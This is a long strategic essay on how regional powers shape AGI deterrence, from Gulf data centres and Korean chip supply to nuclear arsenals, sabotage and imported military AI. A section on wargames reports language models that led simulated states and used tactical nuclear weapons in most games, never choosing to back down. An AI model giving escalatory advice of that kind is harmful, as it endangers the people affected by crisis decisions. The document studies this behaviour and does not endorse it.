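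The war has therefore changed the design of Gulf data centres more clearly than it has driven investors away. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reports that speakers at a forum in June predicted that big companies would not leave the Gulf, though the report appeared in an Emirati newspaper. Money is also still moving in the other direction, out of the Gulf. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi in November and that funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20–30 billion. But a Gulf fund's purchase of OpenAI shares is not evidence that OpenAI's backers will pay for buildings within range of Iran.

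When an American company moves part of a frontier AI project to the Gulf, the main effect on AGI deterrence is that more states can attack the project. Iran can hit a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a drone, whereas only a few great powers could bomb one in Texas.

The obvious objection is that Iran was fighting a war and hit American-linked property within its reach, rather than trying to stop AGI. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making investment in Gulf data centers a test of loyalty and then using them for its own military, which is an argument about alliance politics rather than superintelligence. The sites were also not vital to any AGI project. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, due in 2026, are about a tenth of what OpenAI was already using at the end of 2025. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, described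 the first phase as a way to connect Emirati agencies and businesses to advanced models, which is inference rather than training.

The strikes are therefore good evidence that such sites are vulnerable, but they provide no evidence that anyone will attack them to prevent AGI. The sites would matter more strategically if the full 5 gigawatts of capacity were built and OpenAI trained its best models there.

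The UAE's precautions against Iranian drones could create a different problem. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres to stay vulnerable and far from cities, and they warn that even rumours of fortification could make rivals fear a secret bid for dominance. A network of buried halls built to survive drones would also be harder for China to disable or for inspectors to check. These problems can arise without Iran and the UAE competing to train models, since Iran needed only drones to threaten data centres and the UAE needed only land, electricity, money and an agreement with Washington to host them.

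### Memory chips and the Korean peninsula

Some regional powers make things that every AGI project needs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of whether governments are still able to restrain AI, points out that a handful of suppliers make the world's high-bandwidth memory and chip-making machines. South Korean firms dominate that memory market. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chain is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

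In principle, Seoul could slow both American and Chinese developers by halting chip exports. It is very unlikely to do so deliberately, since this would damage its largest industry and anger the ally that protects it from North Korea. A halt would also take time to have an effect, because laboratories that already have their chips could finish their training runs. The shortage would instead affect the next generation of data centres.

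War is a more plausible cause of a halt than policy. The political scientist James Fearon mentions, in a chapter from the same collection as Mueller's, that Seoul is within range of a conventional missile barrage from North Korea. Several of the biggest memory chip plants are in the province around Seoul, so a Korean war over an unrelated dispute could delay AGI everywhere. It could also upset deterrence if China had a large stock of memory chips and American firms did not, because Washington might fear that a temporary shortage would cost it the lead.

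South Korea's position would also give it influence over any agreement to limit AI. Barnett recommends keeping chip production concentrated, because inspectors can then track new chips from a few factories. South Korea would have this influence even if it had never trained a model, and North Korea's AI programme, whatever its extent, does not affect it.

### Small arsenals and the fear of disarmament

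India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. The worst possibility for these states is that a country with AGI could destroy their weapons before they could use them.

Fearon thinks AGI is very unlikely to free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. That would require either a first strike that destroys every enemy weapon or a defence that stops every one, and he expects neither. A first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right against submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores, and nobody could rehearse it. Even without AGI, the defender can add decoys, move launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could also get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling a small bomb into a port or leaving one on the seabed.

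North Korea is Fearon's main example of how far nuclear weapons protect a weak state. It has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it or make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AGI might make the stronger side stronger, but the weaker side could still bid by accepting more of that risk.

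His argument depends on forces that are well hidden and well dispersed, and it is weaker for small arsenals. Suppose an attacker has a probability *p* of destroying each of *n* warheads, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − p^n

The table applies this to the approximate arsenals that SIPRI reported for the start of 2025.

| Arsenal | p = 95% | p = 99% | p = 99.9% |
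|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 50 warheads | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| Pakistan, 170 warheads | over 99.9% | 82% | 16% |
| China, 600 warheads | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 45% |

At 99 per cent, an attacker would almost certainly fail against China but would have a better than even chance of disarming North Korea. The defender's real odds could be worse, because several warheads may share a launcher or storage site and one successful cyberattack on the command system could disable them all. They could also be better, because decoys would lower *p*. An American president might not accept even a 5 per cent chance of losing Los Angeles. Fearon expects leaders to be cautious for this reason and because nobody could be sure of the true value of *p*.

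However, governments act on what they believe, and a frightened one may not work through Fearon's reasoning. Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the actual rate of progress towards AGI than on what leaders think about it. Patell and Guest (2026) similarly argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they thought AGI could give the United States a decisive advantage, even if it never could. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely, but they still count preventive war among the dangers of racing. Analysts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a RAND group that includes Mueller at the low end.

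A nuclear-armed regional power that feared being disarmed would probably strengthen its own arsenal before it attacked another country's data centre. Pakistan could add launchers and better protect its communications, but it almost certainly couldn't destroy an American AI project. Some ways of protecting an arsenal are dangerous. Fearon mentions that a state could program its missiles to need no contact after launch, which would protect them from hackers but also make them impossible to recall. Spreading warheads among more units in a crisis makes theft or unauthorised use more likely.

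These states therefore have a stake in AGI deterrence even though they can do little to enforce it. American promises of restraint aimed only at China would not reassure North Korea or Pakistan. Pakistan might fear American AGI directly, or fear that the United States would use it to find Pakistani launchers for India. Either fear would remain even if India stopped training its own models. Fearon's argument does not cover states without nuclear weapons, such as Iran and South Korea, and he accepts that AGI could help an attacker take territory from them.

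### Saboteurs with little to lose

A state that can't compete in AI may have more reason to sabotage its rivals' projects than a state that can. Delaney makes this point about Russia rather than China, which can at least hope to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The same reasoning applies to North Korea and Iran. The United States couldn't retaliate in kind for North Korean sabotage, because North Korea has no AI industry worth attacking.

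North Korea also has capable hackers. The FBI held it responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Corrupting a training run unnoticed is a different task from stealing cryptocurrency, and nobody has publicly shown that Pyongyang can do it. But it would lose little by trying. Mueller notes that strong defences deter an attacker only if it would lose something by attacking, since otherwise it may as well try even when success is unlikely.

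Such a saboteur could weaken the deterrence that MAIM is supposed to create. A threat of attack restrains a developer only if holding back would prevent the attack. If North Korea would attack American laboratories whatever they were doing, American firms would gain no protection by slowing down and would have strong reason to fortify their laboratories.

Mistaken blame is the more immediate danger. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who carried it out, but the victim will still want to know. If a US training run failed during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States might blame China for sabotage by North Korea. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make this problem worse by imitating the coding style and habits of another country's hackers.

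Such attacks would probably be rare. A weak state that is caught faces retaliation it can't match, and North Korea's leaders have so far put survival first. North Korea also gains from stealing AI models, which would be harder if an attack led the models' owners to tighten security.

Regional powers can also join another country's sabotage campaign. Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. Israel took part because it feared Iran, and a similar partnership could one day target an AI project. But a nuclear programme in the region threatens Israel directly. A regional power would take such a risk against an AI project in California or Hangzhou only if the project looked equally threatening, and few would join an operation against their own supplier.

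Rivalry could do more harm to a coalition that tried to limit AI by agreement. Barnett imagines the United States and China each bringing their allies into a system that puts large clusters of chips in monitored data centres. He warns that governments may refuse to include chips at military sites, or may stockpile chips before the rules begin. India would probably not open its military data centres unless Pakistan and China did the same, and Pakistan would want the equivalent from India. India and Pakistan together have few enough chips today that the great powers could tolerate a refusal. Barnett thinks the system could handle a few states staying outside it, through pressure or the threat of force, but that enough untracked hardware would make it unworkable. Ordinary military secrecy between neighbours would create this obstacle even if neither was trying to train a frontier model.

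### When a neighbour becomes the Nth country

A regional race to build powerful models would affect AGI deterrence directly in one situation, if the cost of a dangerous capability fell far enough for regional powers to train it themselves. Barnett cites estimates that better methods divide the compute needed for a given level of ability by between 3 and 60 each year. If a capability first takes *X* operations to train and a state can afford *Y*, and the requirement falls by a factor *a* every year, the state has to wait

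t = ln(X ÷ Y) ÷ ln(a) years

Suppose the first model that can automate AI research takes 5 × 10^27 operations to train, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. South Korea's A.X K1 took about 2 × 10^24, or 2,500 times less. With the compute used for A.X K1, South Korea could train an equally capable model after about seven years at the slow rate, or about two at the fast rate. With ten times as much compute, the wait would fall to five years or sixteen months. Nobody knows how much compute such a model would take, and past rates may not continue, but these estimates show why a lack of chips can't exclude regional powers forever.

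Strategists had a similar worry about nuclear weapons from the late 1950s. They called it the Nth country problem, after whichever state would be next to build a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have one by the 1970s, but nine have one today.

The comparison with nuclear proliferation holds in several respects. Governments could not keep knowledge of bomb design secret. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published material, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Governments instead controlled plutonium and enriched uranium, and Barnett's plan would control AI chips in the same way. Regional rivalry also drove nuclear proliferation. China tested a bomb in 1964 and India in 1974, and when India tested again in May 1998, Pakistan followed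 within weeks. Great powers tried to stop some of the latecomers by force or sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a bomb still needs roughly as much plutonium or enriched uranium as it always has, a matter of kilograms, while better methods cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability by a factor of about three every year. Reactors and enrichment plants are also specialised, whereas the chips that could train a dangerous model can also run a tax office's chatbot. Unlike a bomb, a model can be copied, and Barnett finds no reliable way for a government to prove that it has deleted every copy.

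Catching up late is also less useful in AI than in nuclear weapons, at least for deterring the leaders. North Korea's fiftieth warhead can destroy a city however many warheads the United States has. In AI, the power that MAIM is meant to prevent depends on how far ahead a state is, as Delaney stresses. A state that reached today's frontier in 2031 would be years behind the leaders and could perhaps dominate a neighbour, but no one else.

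But MAIM also concerns dangers other than dominance. A latecomer could lose control of its system or use it to design a pathogen, and either would endanger the great powers however far ahead they were. They would then have the same reason to sabotage a project in Delhi or Islamabad as one in each other's territory, and they would have many more places to watch.

Neighbours racing each other to build AGI would be much harder to deter than a single latecomer, which might stop in return for money or a security guarantee. Two rivals that feared each other would both have to stop at once, and each would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They would also be tempted to skip safety tests to finish first. If India and Pakistan were racing, an outside power that sabotaged only India's project would be helping Pakistan, and India would treat the sabotage as taking sides.

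However, neighbours might never need to train such a model themselves. Open models now trail closed ones by months, while South Korea, in the example, would have to wait between sixteen months and seven years to build its own. If developers kept publishing at the present rate, both sides would download the dangerous capability long before either could build it. Regional powers would mainly train their own models only if developers or governments held back the most dangerous ones. Barnett does not call for a halt now, but he recommends measures such as tracking chips so that governments can restrain AI development later if they decide they must. Holding back dangerous models could give the great powers more time to prepare, but it would also give a reason to train its own to any regional power determined to have such a model for fear that its neighbour would get one first.

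## What imported AI does to conventional stability between rivals

Two neighbours that never train a dangerous model can still go to war with each other, and the AI they import could make that more or less likely. Conventional stability, in which neither expects to gain by starting or widening a non-nuclear war, does not require equal forces. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models a dispute over territory in which a state prefers fighting if

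p × (1 − c) > q

Here p is a state's chance of winning, c is the share of the territory's value that a war would destroy, and q is the share the state already holds. Suppose c is 10 per cent. A state with even odds values a war at 45 per cent of the territory, so it would want to fight if it held only 30 per cent. The same division would be stable between unequal states if the one holding 30 per cent had a 30 per cent chance of winning. It would value a war at 27 per cent and its stronger neighbour would value one at 63 per cent, so both would rather keep what they have.

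Nuclear stability concerns whether either side has reason to use nuclear weapons, and it can hold even when conventional stability fails. India and Pakistan, for example, have fought since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but neither has used them. The two kinds of stability are still connected. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that new technology can make leaders overconfident in a crisis and so increase the danger of nuclear war.

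### Why a cheaper deal can fail

In the equal pair, the state holding 70 per cent could give up 15 points and keep 55, whereas a war would be worth only 45 to it. Both sides can therefore do at least as well without fighting, which leaves the question of why they would ever fight.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational states go to war. Each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has reason to bluff about them. And even if both know everything, neither can bind itself to keep a bargain once it becomes strong enough to demand more.

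In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis examined how one state's precautions can threaten its neighbour even if neither wants a war. He thought the danger depended on whether attacking was easier than defending and whether each side could tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. It was greatest when attacking was easier and the two kinds of preparation looked the same.

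AI makes it hard to tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones, which is Jervis's second test. The same downloaded model can plan an invasion or the defence against one, and a drone that homes in on tanks can be used against an attacker's or a defender's. The first test, whether attack or defence has the advantage, is harder to apply, but the largely static front in Ukraine suggests that cheap guided drones have not made attacking easier overall.

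### When attacking costs less

Cheap machines reduce the money and especially the lives an attacker risks in a single attack. Nobody dies when an enemy shoots down an American Predator drone, and *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) puts the drone's cost at just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for a crewed aircraft that does similar reconnaissance.

In Powell's model, a less destructive war leaves less room for a deal. If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy 10 per cent of the territory's value, both prefer peace as long as each holds between 45 and 55 per cent of the territory. If war would destroy only 2 per cent, the range shrinks to 49 to 51 per cent. A small change in strength, or a small misjudgement, can then make fighting look worthwhile.

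An inexpensive attack can still lead to a war with heavy losses. Ukraine and Russia both have inexpensive drones, and their war has been ruinous. A government that considers only the first night's losses may start a war in which the losses are far greater.

Cheap AI can also help keep the peace by making defence affordable. Powell describes a state that fights because deterring its enemy year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. A state that can watch its border with $500 listening posts and defend it with guided drones has less reason to start such a war.

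### Strength that nobody can count

A software update doesn't change how a drone looks, so satellites can't detect it the way they can count tanks. A rival may know that an army has bought 10,000 drones without knowing whether they can still hit their targets when jammed.

Suppose state B thinks state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war if A's new targeting software works and a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't. If war would destroy 10 per cent of the prize, A will settle for no less than 54 per cent of it if the software works, and for 36 per cent if it doesn't. B can offer 54 per cent and keep 46 for certain. Or it can offer 36 per cent and keep 64 if the software doesn't work, but if it does, A will fight, and the war would be worth only 36 per cent to B. The low offer is better on average unless B thinks the software is more than about 64 per cent likely to work, so B can reason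 perfectly well and still accept a large risk of war.

A could reduce that risk by showing B what its software can do, but B would then change its camouflage, adjust its jammers or repair the flaw that A's hackers were planning to use. A therefore has more reason to hide its software than its tanks, which lose less of their value when the enemy has seen them.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tested whether this kind of uncertainty makes people more aggressive. In two exercises in 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of national-security experience led Green State, which was defending a small ally against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One had an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its forces and government, and the other knew only that Purple had AI systems. The organisers scripted Purple to escalate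 in every round, whatever the players did.

In the opening crisis, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. Overall severity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the mix of responses did. The informed group chose the mildest kind of signal ten times and the uninformed group four times. The uninformed group chose medium-severity responses 60 per cent of the time, partly to probe what Purple could do, compared with 36 per cent for the informed group. After Purple launched conventional strikes across the region, the uninformed players chose significantly harsher conventional retaliation. Some argued for escalating to end the fighting. The groups did not differ in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

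Hidden AI therefore seems to affect how a war widens more than whether a crisis leads to war. But only 29 people took part, and CSIS itself wants larger trials with more players from outside the United States. The escalation was also scripted, so nobody could learn whether restraint would have worked.

Imported AI may be easier for a rival to assess than home-built AI. If Pakistan knows that an Indian headquarters uses Kimi K3, it can download the same weights and test them. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that knowing which models an adversary uses, and for what, may help a state predict the adversary's decisions. Pakistan would still not know what data India had added, or how much Indian officers trusted the model's answers.

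### Minutes instead of days

Speed is dangerous mainly when it gives an advantage to the side that attacks first. In Powell's model, where c is the share of the prize that war destroys, no peaceful division is safe if a state's chance of winning is more than c ÷ (1 − c) higher when it attacks than when it is attacked. If war destroys 10 per cent of the prize, a gap of 12 points is enough. Two equally strong neighbours that would each win 56 per cent of the time by attacking first, and 44 per cent if attacked first, would both be tempted to attack.

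AI could increase an attacker's advantage by letting it find and hit many targets before the defender moves them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that American units using Maven needed only twenty people to match the output of a 2003 targeting cell of more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. But a defender with the same tools could disperse its aircraft sooner, so the attacker would not necessarily benefit if both sides became faster.

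People under time pressure may also accept a machine's advice without checking it. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely than the public to trust the algorithm too much, which is mildly reassuring about officers who have trained with AI. But the cadets were answering a twelve-minute survey, which can't reproduce the pressure of a crisis. Armies that import a system without training people to use it may do worse.

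Ignoring a machine can be just as deadly as trusting one. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, automated warnings can pause an engagement when they detect a risk, but relying too heavily on AI leaves less time for diplomacy.

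### Models playing at war

Several recent experiments have put AI in charge of both sides. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated crises between nuclear-armed powers, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could contradict the announcement. They moved at the same time. Occasionally the software replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was a mistake.

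AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the war games in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline. The percentages are rough because there were so few games, but an AI adviser that seems cautious in a slow exercise may behave quite differently when a deadline is near.

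League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a much calmer result at first. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, which is closer to India's situation than Payne's superpower contest is. The states avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the states again avoided war, without demonstrations. The players started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

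The instruction may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because each version had only a few runs and the players could write their own moves instead of picking from Payne's menu. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) instead blame training text that contains much more about coercion than about backing down. They also think games between models are better evidence about the models than about how people would fight.

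Payne's results are also weak evidence of how a downloaded Qwen or Kimi would behave after a regional army's general staff had fine-tuned it on its own war plans, because the three models tested were closed and have since been superseded. League and Dawson's result still suggests that the staff should check whether a model's advice changes when they ask how to end a crisis instead of how to win one.

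### Losing a supplier, with numbers

A state that expects to become weaker may fight while it still can. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A war costs each side 0.1 and settles who gets the prize in both years. One of the states would win today with a probability of 0.6, but it is about to lose the supplier of its targeting software. War now is worth

0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1

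If the weakening state waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year plus whatever its stronger rival concedes next year. The rival must concede at least what the weakened state could get by fighting then, but will never concede so much that the rival would rather fight.

| Odds next year | War now | Peace, if the rival later concedes the minimum | Peace, if the rival later concedes the maximum |
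|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If the odds fall to 0.3, peace can still be the better choice. If they fall to 0.1 and the rival concedes as little as it can, war is the better choice. Powell's condition for certain war uses the maximum concession, and by that standard a peaceful deal is possible even at 0.1. That deal depends on the declining state believing that a stronger rival will be generous next year, and it has little reason to believe this. The assumption about this year in both columns is also optimistic, since few governments would hand over an entire disputed province for twelve months of peace.

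The problem gets worse when the dispute goes on indefinitely and both states care about the distant future. Powell shows that a lasting fall in one side's odds of winning then leads to war if it exceeds c ÷ (1 − c), even with the most generous concessions, because no single year's concessions can make up for being weaker in every later year.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Fall in the odds that leads to war |
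|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 30% | more than 43 points |
| 50% or more | no fall is large enough |

The last row matters for India and Pakistan. If they expected a full war to destroy half of what they were fighting over, which a nuclear exchange easily could, no change in their odds of winning a conventional fight would justify starting the war. A brief strike might still look worthwhile if both expected it to stay limited.

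The shift must also be fast. A state that loses 20 points over ten years loses about two a year, and its rival can compensate it for each small loss. Regular releases of open models should therefore cause less trouble than one large delivery that only one side receives.

There is no evidence that any of the best-documented imports or updates shifted the probability of winning a war by even 11 points. Ukraine's guidance modules may triple a pilot's hit rate, but a hit rate does not measure the probability of winning. Azerbaijan's imported drones are a stronger candidate because they helped to defeat Armenia in 2020, but Azerbaijan also had better tactics and a larger budget. Azerbaijan, the side growing stronger, attacked first, rather than Armenia, the declining state in Powell's terms. Armenia's failure to offer enough to avoid the war looks more like misjudgement than like a preventive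 attack.

Supplier cut-offs have not clearly led a state to attack before it weakened, either. When Washington blocked Pakistan's F-16s in 1990, Pakistan did not attack India before its air force declined. An abrupt cut-off, like the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, leaves no time for such an attack because the state has already lost its advantage when it hears the news. Its rival then has a temporary lead and the stronger reason to act before access returns. A public delivery schedule is more dangerous for the recipient's rival, which can see exactly how long it has before the delivery.

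### The same models on both sides

Open models can prevent such shifts if both neighbours adopt them equally quickly and have the chips to run them. Equal access would still not ensure stability, because a model that helps whoever attacks first gives each side a reason to attack before the other does.

Better surveillance is a more promising source of stability. Thomas Mahnken and colleagues call this "deterrence by detection". If drones reveal an army massing near the border, the other side can prepare and the attacker loses the advantage of surprise. Imported image-recognition software helps by sorting through more footage than any staff could watch. Better surveillance also gives both governments a more accurate idea of who would win, which weakens one of Fearon's two reasons for war.

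But heavy surveillance has not always prevented surprise attacks. Israel watched Gaza with drones, sensors and cameras, and Hamas still surprised it in October 2023. Ukraine's advance into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 surprised Russian forces, which had been flying drones over the war for two years. Images that warn a defender can also help an attacker choose targets. In the CSIS exercises, players wanted more reconnaissance but worried that Purple's automated warning systems would misclassify it as preparation for an attack.

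### A lost drone and a lost crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg tested whether the crew made the difference.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had thirty minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Everything was the same for each team except what it read about the aircraft. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

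| Response | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or shows of force, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If three teams were going to strike whether or not the aircraft had a crew, this exact split would have occurred by chance only one time in 35. In a survey, 158 American officers also chose milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

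Real incidents also fit this pattern. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". Yet a crew can sometimes help end a crisis. Pakistan captured an Indian pilot in February 2019 and returned him two days later, which gave both governments a way to de-escalate.

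Lin-Greenberg's players were Americans, whose air force can easily replace a Predator. He expects a state with few drones to abandon restraint sooner. In another game, he found that players were more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. His experiment also concerns the side that loses a drone, while a government whose city or air base was hit by one may not care that it had no pilot aboard.

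### More fighting without a bigger war

About 100 countries now have access to military drones. In his later book, Lin-Greenberg finds that leaders use force in more situations because of drones, though these confrontations do not necessarily widen. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that Lin-Greenberg calls the temptation to use them a "moral hazard". In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their airspace, but when three Russian jets flew into Estonia's airspace, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing.

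Whether this makes a major war more likely depends on how often armed incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. Suppose two neighbours have four incidents a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a major war. The yearly risk is about 8 per cent. If drones triple the number of incidents and halve the chance that each escalates, the risk rises to about 11 per cent. With three times as many incidents, the risk would fall only if each were less than a third as likely to escalate as before. Nobody has measured both the frequency of incidents and the chance of escalation for any pair of regional rivals.

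The two Koreas come closest to the hopeful case. In December 2022, North Korean drones flew over the South, one of them near Seoul, and South Korea sent its own drones north in reply. No wider fighting followed. But in 2025, South Korean prosecutors accused former president Yoon Suk Yeol of ordering drone flights over Pyongyang in 2024 to provoke a clash that would justify martial law. Yoon denied the charge. If it is true, the flights are an extreme example of moral hazard, since few leaders would risk a crew on such a scheme.

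India and Pakistan are a less clear-cut example. Their fighting in May 2025 began with Indian air and missile strikes, continued with drones on both sides, and reached each other's air bases before a ceasefire on the fourth day. The use of drones did not prevent this escalation. Neither side launched a ground invasion, but fear of nuclear war could explain that restraint just as well as the use of aircraft without pilots.

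Israel and Iran moved from limited exchanges to a larger war. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which stopped nearly all of them with its partners' help and replied with a small strike. Fourteen months later the two countries fought for twelve days. Israel said it attacked to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, which would have been the kind of lasting shift in power that Powell's model describes. Israel would have had that motive even if neither country had imported or built any AI, though better targeting tools may have made the attack look more likely to succeed.
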